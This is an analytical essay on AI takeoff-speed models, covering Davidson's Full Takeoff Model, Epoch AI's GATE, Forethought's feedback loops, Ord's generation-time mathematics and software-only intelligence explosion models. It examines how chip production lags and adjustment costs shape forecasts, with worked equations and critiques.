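In the FTM, takeoff depends mainly on the effective compute in the largest training run, and much of the growth in that compute can happen without new chips. Davidson's central estimates for the period after the wake-up, excluding AI's own contribution, are as follows.

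| Source of growth | Rate per year | Needs new chips? |
|---|---|---|
| More chips in the world | 22% | Yes |
| A larger share of the world's chips in one training run | 75%, until the share reaches about 10% | No |
| More efficient chips | About 23% at first, eventually up to 88% | Yes, after the adoption delay |
| Better software | 31% | No |

The initial rates add up to 151%, of which 106 percentage points require no new chips. The largest contribution is from concentrating existing chips in a single training run. Davidson describes a developer that buys most of a year's output from TSMC or NVIDIA and trains a model with a hundred times more computing power than any before it. These chips can be of an existing design, so the adoption delay is irrelevant.

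The share of available chips used in one training run has a limit. Davidson expects room for a 10-fold to 1,000-fold increase when AI becomes able to do 20% of cognitive tasks. At 75% a year, a 10-fold increase takes about three years. Once the share reaches its limit, training runs can grow only through more chips, better chips and better software, and the production lag affects more of the growth. The 75% rate is very uncertain, because developers would have to spread one training run efficiently over far more chips than before, and Davidson does not know how long the engineering would take.

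The lag also matters more if training human-level AI takes little compute. Developers could then have a capable system before the world has enough chips to run it in place of all the workers it could replace. Davidson's main measure of takeoff requires both the system and the chips, so the end of the takeoff would depend on how quickly factories could make more chips.

### The 2023 forecast

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which announced the model's website, describes a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 samples. The *Description* gives a median takeoff length of 3.6 years, counting only runs in which takeoff ends before 2100. The median end date is 2045. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the funder for which Davidson wrote the report, gives the model's median prediction as "just 3 years".

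Davidson's best guess is that training AI for all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI for 20% of them. At the initial rates in the table, with no help from AI, closing that gap would take about six years, or longer if concentration reached its limit before then. In the simulation, AI automates more research and production as it improves, and Davidson reports that this makes takeoff about 2.5 times shorter.

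In his personal forecast, Davidson gave about a 10% chance to a takeoff of less than three months, 25% to less than one year, 50% to less than three years and 80% to less than ten, if human-level AI arrives by 2100. These probabilities assume a median training requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP using 2020 algorithms. With a median of about 10³¹ FLOP, he would have given 40% to a takeoff of less than one year.

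In a takeoff that short, the one-year delay would keep the hardware loop from contributing, since no chip designed after the start could go on sale before the end. Davidson therefore expects the fastest takeoffs to depend heavily on developers using a larger fraction of the world's existing chips. In a takeoff of 3.6 years, chips designed in the first 2.6 years could go on sale before the end, but the later ones would have only months to spread through the world's stock of chips.

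## Epoch's GATE model: a rising price for fast expansion

In Davidson's model, a new chip design has no effect for a year, no matter how much anyone would pay to have it sooner. GATE instead lets buyers add as much computing power as they want immediately, but the price of each unit rises steeply with the speed at which they expand the compute stock, so a lag appears only because slower expansion is cheaper.

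The buyer in GATE is a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker economists use to work out how a well-run economy would develop. Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides the available compute between training AI systems and running them. *GATE* searches for the plan that gives an average household the most satisfaction from consumption over time. By default, the planner knows in advance how much compute it takes to automate each task.

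### From research to installed compute without a wait

Three equations connect hardware research to the compute that AI systems run on. The first describes hardware efficiency, H:

H′/H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ

The left side is the growth rate of H, and R is yearly spending on hardware research in dollars. The exponent λ sets how much extra spending helps, and φ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as chips improve. The constant θ makes the equation match the current growth rate, which is 27.5% a year in Epoch AI's documentation, or a doubling every 2.5 years. Everything on the right side refers to the present, so the planner's research spending today improves today's chips.

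The full model multiplies this growth rate by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as H approaches a physical ceiling. The default ceiling is 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar, 100,000 times the starting value. The factor falls by 0.2 with each tenfold increase in H.

The second equation describes the compute stock, which has the letter Q in GATE:

Q′ = N × H − δ × Q

N is what the year's new chips would cost at the base price, before any premium for speed. Multiplying N by H gives the computing power these chips add. Davidson's version of this equation uses the hardware efficiency of d years ago, whereas GATE's uses today's.

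The last term is wear, δ. Epoch AI sets it at 30% a year, based on the Titan supercomputer's 18,688 graphics processors, which lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. Epoch AI also cites obsolescence as a reason for the high rate, but that reason is weaker because Q counts operations, and an outdated chip performs as many as it did when new. It leaves the stock only when it breaks or its owner has a better use for the power and space.

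The third equation adds software efficiency, S, to give effective compute, C:

C′ = C × S′/S − δ × C + N × H × S

The first term is the gain from better software, which applies to all of C. The second is the effective compute lost as chips wear out, and the third is what new chips add. Suppose C is 100 units, S grows at the default rate of 70% a year, worn-out chips remove 30 units a year, and new chips add 100. C then grows by 70 − 30 + 100 = 140 units a year. The equation holds as long as the stock is far below the amount of computing that would noticeably heat the planet. The default for this limit is 10¹⁰ times the starting stock.

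Newly installed chips can also contribute to AI training immediately. GATE models training as one continuous run, to which the planner adds compute every year, so it leaves out even the months that a real training run takes. *GATE* argues that because training budgets grow exponentially, most of the total compute is recent, so it makes little difference whether developers add it smoothly or in separate runs.

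The only thing like a fixed delay in GATE comes from its solver, which advances one year at a time. A change within a year may therefore not affect the next stage until the following year. Shorter steps would shrink this delay, and Epoch AI reports that other step lengths give similar results if they are short enough.

### What speed costs

The premium for speed comes from a fourth equation:

X = Q / (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × N × H / Q)^χ − 1]

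X is the amount the planner actually spends on new chips. N × H / Q is the computing power the planner adds in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. The timescale a (2 years by default) and the exponent χ (4 by default) determine how steeply the cost rises.

The equation becomes easier to read with these defaults. If u is the yearly addition as a fraction of the stock, the average price of new compute, as a multiple of the base price, is

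X / N = 1 + 3u + 4u² + 2u³

The last unit that the planner buys costs more than the average, (1 + 2u)³ times the base price.

| Yearly additions, % of stock | Growth of stock after wear | Average price | Price of the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 2.3 times base | 4.1 times base |
| 50% | 20% | 3.75 times base | 8 times base |
| 100% | 70% | 10 times base | 27 times base |
| 200% | 170% | 39 times base | 125 times base |

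Adding 200% of the existing chip stock instead of 100% doubles the number of new chips and multiplies the total bill by almost eight. For ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, GATE uses a gentler formula with an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year, so adding 100% of the stock in a year costs only 1.5 times the base price.

The timescale of two years comes from John VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), which covers 635 fab construction projects between 1990 and 2020. Fabs took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. Epoch AI allows values from one to four years. There is less evidence for the exponent. Epoch AI argues that the supply chain for AI chips is harder to expand than ordinary capital, so the exponent should be well above 2, and chooses a range from 3 to 5. At additions of 100% a year, the average price is 4.3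 times the base price with an exponent of 3 and 24 times with an exponent of 5.

The formula for the average price includes the timescale and the speed of expansion only as a product, so doubling either one has the same effect on the price. At additions of 100% a year, the average price is 3.75 times the base price with a timescale of one year and 39 times with a timescale of four years.

A longer construction timescale therefore slows the stock's growth but does not delay the first new chip. A budget that adds 100% to the stock in a year at the default timescale would add 64% with a timescale of four years and 153% with a timescale of one year.

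The planner can save a lot of money by spreading purchases out. Suppose the planner quadruples the stock of chips at a constant growth rate and no chips wear out. At the base price, the new chips would cost three times the value of the original stock. Quadrupling the stock in one year costs about 54 times that value, in two years 17 times, and in four years 8 times. How long the planner takes depends on how much the extra compute is worth in the meantime. If AI becomes very valuable, the planner pays more to expand faster and the lag shrinks, which cannot happen with Davidson's fixed delay.

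Foresight weakens the lag further, because a planner who knows that AI will soon automate a large share of work can start buying chips years earlier, at moderate prices. Real investors are less certain, and a chipmaker that builds too many fabs too early may go bankrupt. GATE has an optional setting in which the planner is unsure how much work AI will ever be able to automate. According to *GATE*, this uncertainty should reduce or delay investment.

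#### A remark about lost investment

In Epoch AI's example, the timescale a is one year and adjustment costs grow quadratically. Investing at a rate of 100% of the current stock per year then supposedly loses about 70% of the investment to adjustment costs. The paper includes the same remark about ordinary capital.

The cost equation does not give this result. With χ = 2 and a = 1, spending equal to the value of the stock satisfies u + u²/2 = 1, so u is 0.73, which means about 73% of the money becomes new compute and 27% is lost. The remark may have confused these two shares. With the defaults for compute (an exponent of 4 and a timescale of two years), the same spending adds 37% of the stock and 63% of the money is lost. The remark therefore overstates the cost of expansion in the quadratic case but is roughly right for the default.

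#### Problems with the base price

Epoch AI bases the starting value of H on what buyers were paying for NVIDIA's H100. Demand for AI chips was growing rapidly at the time, so that price probably included some premium for speed, and the cost equation adds a second premium. At $30,000 for an H100, additions of 100% a year would raise the average price to $300,000 and the price of the last chip to $810,000. Even a planner who only replaces worn-out chips pays 2.3 times the base price, because the equation also applies to replacements.

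Epoch AI assumes initial spending of $200 billion a year on compute and an initial stock of 10²⁸ FLOP per year for running AI. At the base price, that money would buy 20 times the initial stock. Under the model's cost equation, it buys 1.28 times the initial stock, at almost 16 times the base price. Epoch AI cites estimates of the world's AI hardware that are at least ten times larger than its assumed stock, but it reduced them because developers could not use all of that capacity for AI. If the initial stock were 10²⁹ FLOP per year, the same money would increase it by 51%, at 3.9 times the base price. The initial premium therefore depends heavily on a rough guess about the size of the stock. However, the planner doesn't have to spend $200 billion in the first year, and Epoch AI warns that investment near the start of a simulation can differ a lot from actual investment.

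#### No factories

GATE has no separate stock of fabs. The premium depends only on the ratio of this year's additions to this year's compute stock, so past expansion doesn't make further expansion cheaper. An industry that has added 100% of the stock every year for a decade still pays ten times the base price, although by then it would have built the factories and trained the workers for that pace. A planner who has only been replacing old chips can immediately start adding 200% a year by paying 39 times the base price, although real chipmakers could not deliver that many chips within a few months at any price.

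The equation therefore probably makes long, steady growth too expensive and sudden growth too cheap. The second error matters more in a short takeoff, when demand for chips could rise faster than companies can build fabs.

### A better chip counts as more chips

The premium in GATE depends on how much computing power the planner adds, regardless of how many chips provide it. If a new chip does ten times as much computing for the same price, buying the usual number of chips adds ten times as much computing power, and the planner pays the premium for an expansion of that size.

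Rearranging the cost equation shows this:

(1 + a × u)^χ = 1 + χ × a × X × H / Q

Spending X and hardware efficiency H appear only multiplied together, so a chip that is ten times as efficient has the same effect on the size of this year's additions as a tenfold larger budget for the old chip.

Suppose the planner is adding 100% of the stock each year and H suddenly becomes ten times as high. If spending stays the same, the right side of the equation rises from 81 to 801, and yearly additions rise from 100% to 216% of the stock. The price of the last unit of compute falls by 44%, although the chip has become 90% cheaper per operation. The planner would have to spend 243 times as much for additions to rise tenfold immediately.

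The gain arrives eventually because, as the stock grows, the same additions become a smaller fraction of it and the premium falls. The table below compares the size of the stock with and without the better chip. Growth, wear and spending are the same as in the earlier stock turnover example.

| | With GATE's adjustment cost | Without adjustment cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stock after 1 year | 2.4 times old path | 6.7 times old path |
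| Stock after 2 years | 3.9 times old path | 8.8 times old path |
| Half of the gain arrives | After 3.1 years | After 0.7 years |
| 90% of the gain arrives | After about 8 years | After 2.3 years |

If a fixed delay of one year were added to stock turnover, half of the gain would arrive after 1.7 years. GATE has no fixed delay, but its lag in this example is almost twice as long. GATE's lag is longer for larger improvements. For an improvement of only a few percent, half of the gain arrives after 1.9 years.

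Applying the same expansion cost to a better chip as to extra chips is reasonable if the better chip needs a new fab, but wrong if it needs only new masks, because production then does not have to expand. A cost based on the number of chips or wafers would fit a chip that needs only new masks better. Additions of computing power would then rise tenfold as soon as buyers could get the new chip.

Because of the same feature, better chip designs raise the price of each chip in GATE even when factories produce no more chips. Suppose factories sell the same number of chips every year, at the same base price, while H grows at 27.5% a year. The stock eventually grows at the same rate, and with 30% wear, yearly additions equal 57.5% of the stock. The average price is then 4.4 times the base price, almost double the 2.3 times it would be if chips had stopped improving.

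### Hardware research that runs on money

GATE's research equation depends on dollars spent, whether they pay for people, test equipment or AI, so the model does not separately represent AI that designs chips. AI can speed up hardware research only by making the economy richer, or by making compute valuable enough that the planner chooses to spend more on research. If AI let a chip company do ten times as much research for the same money, R and the growth of H would stay the same.

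*GATE* presents this as a way to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately. Users who expect human researchers to remain a bottleneck can choose a lower λ. Epoch AI also argues that total spending becomes a better measure of research as AI replaces human labour. But the model holds θ constant, so a fall in the cost of a given piece of research has no direct effect.

Extra research spending also has a weak effect. The default for λ is 0.14, so ten times the spending multiplies the growth rate of H by only 1.4, from 27.5% to 38% a year. Doubling the growth rate takes about 140 times the spending. Epoch AI estimates that companies spend about $100 billion a year on hardware research, so doubling would cost about $14 trillion a year, or about 13% of world output at the start of the simulation. Cutting research spending to a fifth would lower the growth rate by only 20%, to 22% a year.

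The value of 0.14 is the product of two numbers. Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated an exponent of about 0.4 for human labour in the development of Stockfish, a chess program. Epoch AI multiplies this by 0.35, because extra money raises the cost of researchers as well as their number. It chose Stockfish because the data for it were by far the best, but developing a chess program is very different from developing a new generation of transistors. In the model, λ ranges from 0.0625 to 1. At the upper end, ten times the spending would make H grow ten times as fast.

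Davidson's law for hardware research is a special case of GATE's equation, with λ = 1 and φ = 0.19. The long-run returns to research are λ divided by φ. If spending grows at a steady rate, H eventually grows at that rate multiplied by the returns, as long as H stays far below its ceiling. Epoch AI adopts Davidson's estimate of 5.2 for the returns, so in the very long run extra research has the same effect in both models. Over the few years of a takeoff, extra research has a much smaller effect in GATE because its λ is smaller.

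Suppose research spending starts to grow at 17% a year, Davidson's rate after the wake-up. Without a ceiling, the growth rate of H in GATE would rise from 27.5% to 32% in ten years. In the corresponding example for Davidson's model, it rose from 21% to 55%. With GATE's default ceiling, the growth rate of H would fall to about 25%, because the approaching limit reduces growth more than the extra spending raises it.

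The paper's value of φ is inconsistent with the documentation. The paper calculates φ as 0.4 / 5.2 = 0.0769 but combines it with λ = 0.14, which implies returns of only 1.8. The documentation's returns of 5.2 would require a φ of about 0.027. The discrepancy has little effect over a takeoff of a few years but a large one over several decades, because φ matters only once H has risen a great deal.

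A fixed delay would not change GATE much, because hardware research responds so weakly. With H growing at 27.5% a year, a one-year delay would make the chips on sale 24% less efficient than the newest designs. A planner whose budget would otherwise have expanded the stock by 100% in a year would then expand it by 90%. The same delay can have severe effects late in Davidson's takeoff, but not in GATE, where AI does no chip research.

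### Criticism of the compute module

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin (2025) discuss GATE in a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Fradkin thinks the part of the model that turns money into effective compute makes too many assumptions about functional form. He would rather let the planner invest in effective compute directly, with a single number for how much each extra dollar buys. Benzell agrees that this part may be too detailed, and would have preferred more thought about how compute turns into automated work.

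Their simplification would make the model easier to understand, and it might be good enough for forecasts of economic growth. But it would treat spending on software research the same as spending on better chips, so the model would omit the main reason software gains would arrive sooner.

In a review that Epoch AI published, Ben Golub praises GATE's distinction between software and hardware gains as realistic and essential to the economics of investment. He says that, to his knowledge, nobody had modelled it before, though Davidson's 2023 model already had a separate hardware stock. Golub calls some of GATE's assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asks for a better explanation of the formula for ordinary capital. He still welcomes explicit formulas because they give researchers something specific to debate.

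Golub also points out that a planner's solution matches a market's if markets are complete enough, apart from the benefits of research that companies cannot keep for themselves. In a competitive market, every buyer would pay the price of the last unit. At additions of 100% a year, that is 27 times the base price, while the average cost is ten times the base price. The owners of scarce fabs and machines would keep the difference as profit. GATE's planner bears only the average cost, which represents labour and materials that the economy has used up. A chipmaker's high profit margin is therefore not evidence that fast expansion uses up as many resources as GATE assumes.

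Benzell also compares GATE to a "laboratory equipment model", in which more spending on the laboratory produces more research, and asks whether progress depends instead on a small number of exceptional people. Fradkin thinks there are plenty of talented people outside AI but that it is hard to get them to move into the field. Epoch AI reduced λ to reflect the rising cost of researchers, which partly addresses this concern. The low value does not represent the time people need to change fields, and it would no longer be appropriate if AI could do the research itself.

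Another objection is that GATE's planner never trains the same kind of system twice, while competing companies do. Benzell suggests dividing training compute by five to account for the five leading laboratories. He adds that this might delay AI progress by only about a year, because compute is growing so quickly.

Benzell and Fradkin are most sceptical of the default forecast, in which world output grows by 23% in 2027. Both put the chance of growth above 20% that year at around one in a thousand. Fradkin doubts that society could overcome the obstacles to higher production so quickly. Benzell argues that 2027 is too soon for the extra output to pay for enough new capital, or for machines to take over physical work. Full automation would require replacing much of today's capital with robots and other new equipment, whereas GATE treats all capital other than computing hardware as the same.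 GATE produces this forecast despite its steep premium on compute, so it may understate delays in the rest of the economy even if that premium is high enough.

Epoch AI says that GATE's results are conditional on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch's forecasts, and that the general patterns are more reliable than the numbers. In Epoch's experience, the results depend most on how much compute it takes to automate work and on the returns to hardware and software research. Epoch does not name the adjustment cost as one of these main drivers, although *GATE* says it remains highly uncertain.

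The paper also acknowledges that the form of its adjustment cost may not fully capture how electricity, infrastructure and the capacity to manufacture advanced chips could limit the growth of compute. Modelling these limits explicitly could substantially change when and how widely AI comes into use. A planner who faces only a rising cost can always buy more compute this year if they value it highly enough, but if every suitable fab is running at full capacity, they have to wait for the next one to open, however much the chips are worth.

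## Models with separate chip loops, and models that take compute supply as given

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model applies the same one-year delay to every gain in chip design, and GATE applies the same cost premium to new computing power whether it comes from better chips or more of them. Some later work models separate feedback loops for improving chips and for producing more of them, each with its own lag. Other models leave out AI's effect on hardware and estimate how far software could advance with a given supply of chips.

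### A different lag for each loop

Forethought treats chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops, alongside one for software. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, robots build and run more factories and mine the raw materials. Davidson and his two co-authors give each loop a rough lag and a rough probability of acceleration. These figures are judgements rather than simulation results, and a modeller could use them as inputs.

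| Loop | Lag | What takes the time | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | Training a new leading model | About 50% | 10¹³-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months | Fitting new techniques into factories and making a stock of new chips | About 65% | A further 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years | Building new fabs | About 80% | A further 10⁵-fold |

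A loop accelerates if each step in AI capability takes less time than the one before. The probabilities do not account for regulation, war or other human obstacles. The last column shows how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits, not counting solar power from space.

Much of the chip technology lag is the time it takes to make enough chips, since factories can start printing a new design within weeks. When Forethought made its estimate, NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months. If the number of chips grew at the same pace, factories would need about a year to make as many new chips as already existed. Revenue also rises when prices rise, so the true wait could be longer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a newer estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, but that figure includes improvements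 in chips as well as growth in their number. A single developer could get enough new chips for a large training run sooner by taking a bigger share of the output.

Forethought expects the loops with shorter lags to start first, partly for reasons unrelated to the lags. AI companies can generate their own training data for software research, and they have direct access to their own staff's working methods. Chip engineers work at other companies, pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship and test their ideas in physical experiments, which makes it harder to train AI to replace them. Chip production also requires advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly. The lags matter too, because a developer in a hurry would work on software first and then, once the software gains ran low, on chip designs that need no changes to the factories.

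The feedback loops with the longest lags are also the most likely to accelerate. Doubling the number of robots doubles how many new robots they can build in a given time, and any improvement in robot design raises output further. The software loop is less likely to accelerate because researchers depend on new ideas, which get harder to find.

Adding a chip loop can only make AI progress faster. But Forethought expects an intelligence explosion that needs better chips to be less sudden than one driven by software alone, because it would happen only if software improvements were too weak to cause an explosion by themselves.

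AI could shorten the lags. In Forethought's "rapid" scenario, software improvements raise effective compute at least a million-fold within months. The resulting AI then shortens both chip lags so much that hardware becomes the main driver of growth before software progress slows. In a "bumpy" scenario, software progress surges and levels off, and fast growth resumes only when the chip loops catch up.

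How far the lags could shrink depends on which steps limit the overall speed. In an appendix, Forethought divides the loops further, with NVIDIA's chip designs taking effect much sooner than ASML's research on lithography machines. Forethought argues that the loops need not run at the speed of their slowest parts, because AI would speed up the quick parts first and the slow parts often contribute little. This is plausible for basic materials science, but seems less so for ASML's research, which Forethought counts among the main drivers of chip technology.

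Forethought finds it conceivable that, at the theoretical limit, effective compute could double every day. As evidence for chip production, it cites fruit flies, which can double in number, brains included, within days, though it concedes that a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software. The comparison shows at most that biology can copy one kind of computing machinery quickly, and it gives little evidence of how soon a fab could do the same.

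### Factories that build factories

Forethought's companion essay, *The industrial explosion*, extends the production loop to the wider economy. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and with current physical technology the robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year. Nanotechnology might eventually produce very small machines that copy themselves faster.

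The physicist Damon Binder estimates a similar rate in *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a Forethought podcast interview. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to work out how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. He concludes that it could double roughly every year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

Doubling time and construction lag are different quantities. Suppose the stock of factories doubles every year but each factory takes two years to build. The factories that open today were started when the stock was a quarter of its present size. Each year, the robots have to start new construction equal to 2.8 times the existing stock, four times as much as if building took no time. An industry with slow construction can therefore double annually only if its factories are very productive for their size.

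Chip production by robots would have a lag before its first cycle as well as the lag within each cycle, because the robots have to be built first. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production doubles about every three years on average, and output cannot rise far above that trend until new factories open. High-precision reducers, a type of gear, limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output.

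### Lags that shrink as AI improves

Forethought's rapid scenario depends on shorter lags, but Forethought does not calculate how much shorter they would need to be. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) works out the mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls the time for one trip around a feedback loop its generation time, and puts it at decades for designing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, months for better methods of training a model, and seconds for improvements to the software that surrounds a finished model.

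For AI capability to become infinite at a definite date, the loop has to run infinitely many times before that date. The generation times must therefore add up to a finite total:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … < ∞

If each generation takes half as long as the last, the total time for all generations is finite. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the times still shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so capability stays finite on every date. Ord shows that a small constant gain per cycle is enough for capability to grow without limit in a finite time if generation times shrink fast enough, but that no gain is large enough if they shrink too slowly.

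He illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI does the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

If no generation can take less than three months to produce, the doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 3 months, and every later one also takes three. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast, whereas without this minimum they would be infinitely fast. Growth is still extremely rapid, with speed multiplying by 16 each year from then on, so a fall in the production lag from years to months would be enough for a fast hardware takeoff.

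Ord thinks every loop probably has a minimum generation time. He expects growth to speed up while AI is shortening the generation times, then to continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they stop falling, and finally to level off. He thinks there are practical limits on how quickly chipmakers can produce a new generation of chips, especially if the chips need a new manufacturing method.

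### Linked research sectors that adjust at once

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a growth model with linked feedback loops. Progress in one research sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

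Two sectors that could not accelerate alone can accelerate together. Suppose that 1% better software raises the yearly improvement in software by 0.8% and in hardware by 0.3%, while 1% better hardware raises the yearly improvement in software by 0.3% and in hardware by 0.6%. Alone, each sector's growth rate would fall over time, because its effect on itself is less than 1%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a simple test for a pair of sectors, based on the general condition in Davidson and colleagues' paper. Growth accelerates if the product of the sectors' effects on each other exceeds the product of the amounts by which their effects on themselves fall short of 1. Here the first product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the second is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so growth accelerates.

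The condition has no term for a production lag. It links the present level of each sector to the present rate of improvement in the others, so hardware adjusts immediately, and a better chip design would speed up software research as soon as the design was finished.

In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in the other sectors produces a singularity within six years. As in the simpler equations earlier, a lag on chips could only postpone a singularity that software could produce alone, but any fixed minimum lag would prevent one that also depends on hardware, as in the example above.

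Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. This finding applies less well to production lags than to labour shortages, because a batch of wafers still has to go through every step of the process even after AI has taken over every task in a fab.

### Software progress on a given supply of chips

The simplest way to handle the hardware lag is to leave AI-designed hardware out. Ord shows how this works in the equations that economists use for AI research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the compute available for research. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is C × A, and software improves at the rate

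A′ = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

The constant δ sets the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and falls when researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, while β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If C is constant, software progress accelerates when λ is greater than β. The amount of compute does not affect whether progress accelerates, but doubling the number of chips multiplies its pace by 2^λ.

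Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate a software intelligence explosion, in which progress does not depend on any increase in physical compute. The outcome depends on how much automation initially speeds up research, the returns to further software research, and how far software is from its physical limits. They give a 60% probability that the explosion would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one. They make this assumption about compute because they are asking whether software alone would be enough to drive the explosion. 80,000 Hours frames the same question as whether doubling research effort makes algorithms at least twice as good when the number of chips is held constant.

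Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is that each doubling of research labour brings about 1.2 doublings of software efficiency, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

A modeller could instead let compute follow an outside forecast, for example one based on chipmakers' plans. AI still could not change the supply, but C would grow. This makes a large difference if the returns to research, λ/β, are below 1. With constant compute, every doubling of software efficiency then takes longer than the last. If compute grows at a steady rate c, software efficiency eventually grows at a steady rate too:

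growth of A = c × λ / (β − λ)

If compute keeps growing, software would eventually grow as fast as compute with returns of 0.5, and four times as fast with returns of 0.8. In the part of Davidson and Houlden's range below 1, software progress therefore fades if compute is fixed but continues if compute grows. With returns above 1, software progress accelerates in both cases.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation organisation METR and eight co-authors, models both fixed and growing compute. In the baseline model, algorithms and training compute determine AI capabilities, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Compute stays constant, so the only feedback loop runs through algorithms. An extension lets economic output pay for more compute, so AI can increase the number of chips by making the economy or its developer richer. A 1% rise in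 output raises additions to compute by 1%, with no delay and no extra cost for expanding faster. AI does not design better chips in either version. The paper leaves separate research sectors for software, hardware and data to future work.

Cunningham and colleagues apply only the fixed-compute version to data, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the economic loops to be slower. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Acceleration would sustain itself if one extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that its AI, Claude, made them four times as productive, when the index had risen by about 16 points since the launch of the company's coding agent. That works out to 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure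 is probably too high. They conclude that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration, although the effect per point appears to be rising.

With these numbers, the loop through algorithms has a strength of about 0.56, where 1 is the threshold, and the extension adds the strength of the economic loops to this. Training compute would supply the missing 0.44 if every index point raised output by about 7%. This estimate leaves out the compute and data that extra output would also buy, so the true requirement would be lower. World output responds far less strongly than that. But the extension also applies to a single company, with its revenue in place of world output, and a leading AI company's revenue might well respond that much. One company can buy more chips by outbidding the others, but if they all try this at once, they run into limits on chip production, which the extension leaves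 out.

### When it is reasonable to ignore AI-designed chips

Omitting AI-designed chips from a model is equivalent to giving them an infinite lag, which leaves only the software strength s in the earlier two-loop equation.

With the same numbers as before, lengthening the hardware delay from one year to infinity hardly changes the growth rate if software is strong, but cuts it from 0.70 to 0.20 a year if software is weak. A software-only model is therefore most accurate when it predicts a fast takeoff, since a slow one may leave time for AI-designed chips to arrive and speed it up.

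The length of the simulated takeoff provides a simple check on results from a model that takes compute supply as given. If takeoff ends within a few months, hardly any chips that AI designed after the start could be in use, so it is reasonable to ignore them. If it lasts five years, the result contradicts the assumption about compute supply, since even new fabs could open in that time.

Holding compute constant is a stronger assumption than ignoring AI-designed chips, because factories keep delivering chips that people designed before the takeoff. If the world's AI computing capacity continued to double every seven months, it would grow 1.8-fold during a six-month takeoff and 3.3-fold during a one-year takeoff, even without help from AI. An outside forecast would include this growth. A developer could also increase its research compute without new chips by moving existing ones from serving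 customers to research.

A software-only model also cannot show what happens after software progress levels off. In Forethought's bumpy scenario, the chip loops drive the next period of fast growth, and their lags determine the length of the pause before it.

### Would software research run short of compute?

The main objection to software-only models is that software research also needs chips for experiments. In 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10% of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments. If the number of AI researchers rose a thousand-fold while the number of chips stayed the same, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

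How serious this would be depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here is how easily thinking can replace experiments. Let L be research labour and E the compute for experiments, both equal to 1 at the start and equally important. Total research effort is then

R = [½ L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

For σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × E. The table shows research effort as a multiple of its starting value when labour increases and compute for experiments does not.

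| Elasticity of substitution σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace experiments) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 (easy to replace experiments) | 4.3 | 266 |

With σ = 0.5, adding AI researchers can at most double the research effort, however many are added. Doubling the compute for experiments would then increase it more than another thousand-fold increase in researchers would, so the supply of chips would limit software progress. In practice the constraint could be tighter than in the table, since AI researchers also run on chips and could leave fewer for experiments.

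Estimates of past research returns do not settle the matter, because they come from a period when compute was also growing rapidly. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

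Defenders of a fast software takeoff have long known that limited compute for experiments could slow it. *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the Situational Awareness essay series on the near future of AI, lists this limit among several plausible bottlenecks and judges that none would definitively slow progress. That still allows for a substantial delay, and the table shows how much its length depends on a number nobody has measured well.

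Cunningham and colleagues discuss a related difficulty, which concerns training runs more than experiments. Research by Hans Gundlach and others shows that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme version of this, capability depends on algorithms A and training compute T as follows:

capability = min(A, T) × T

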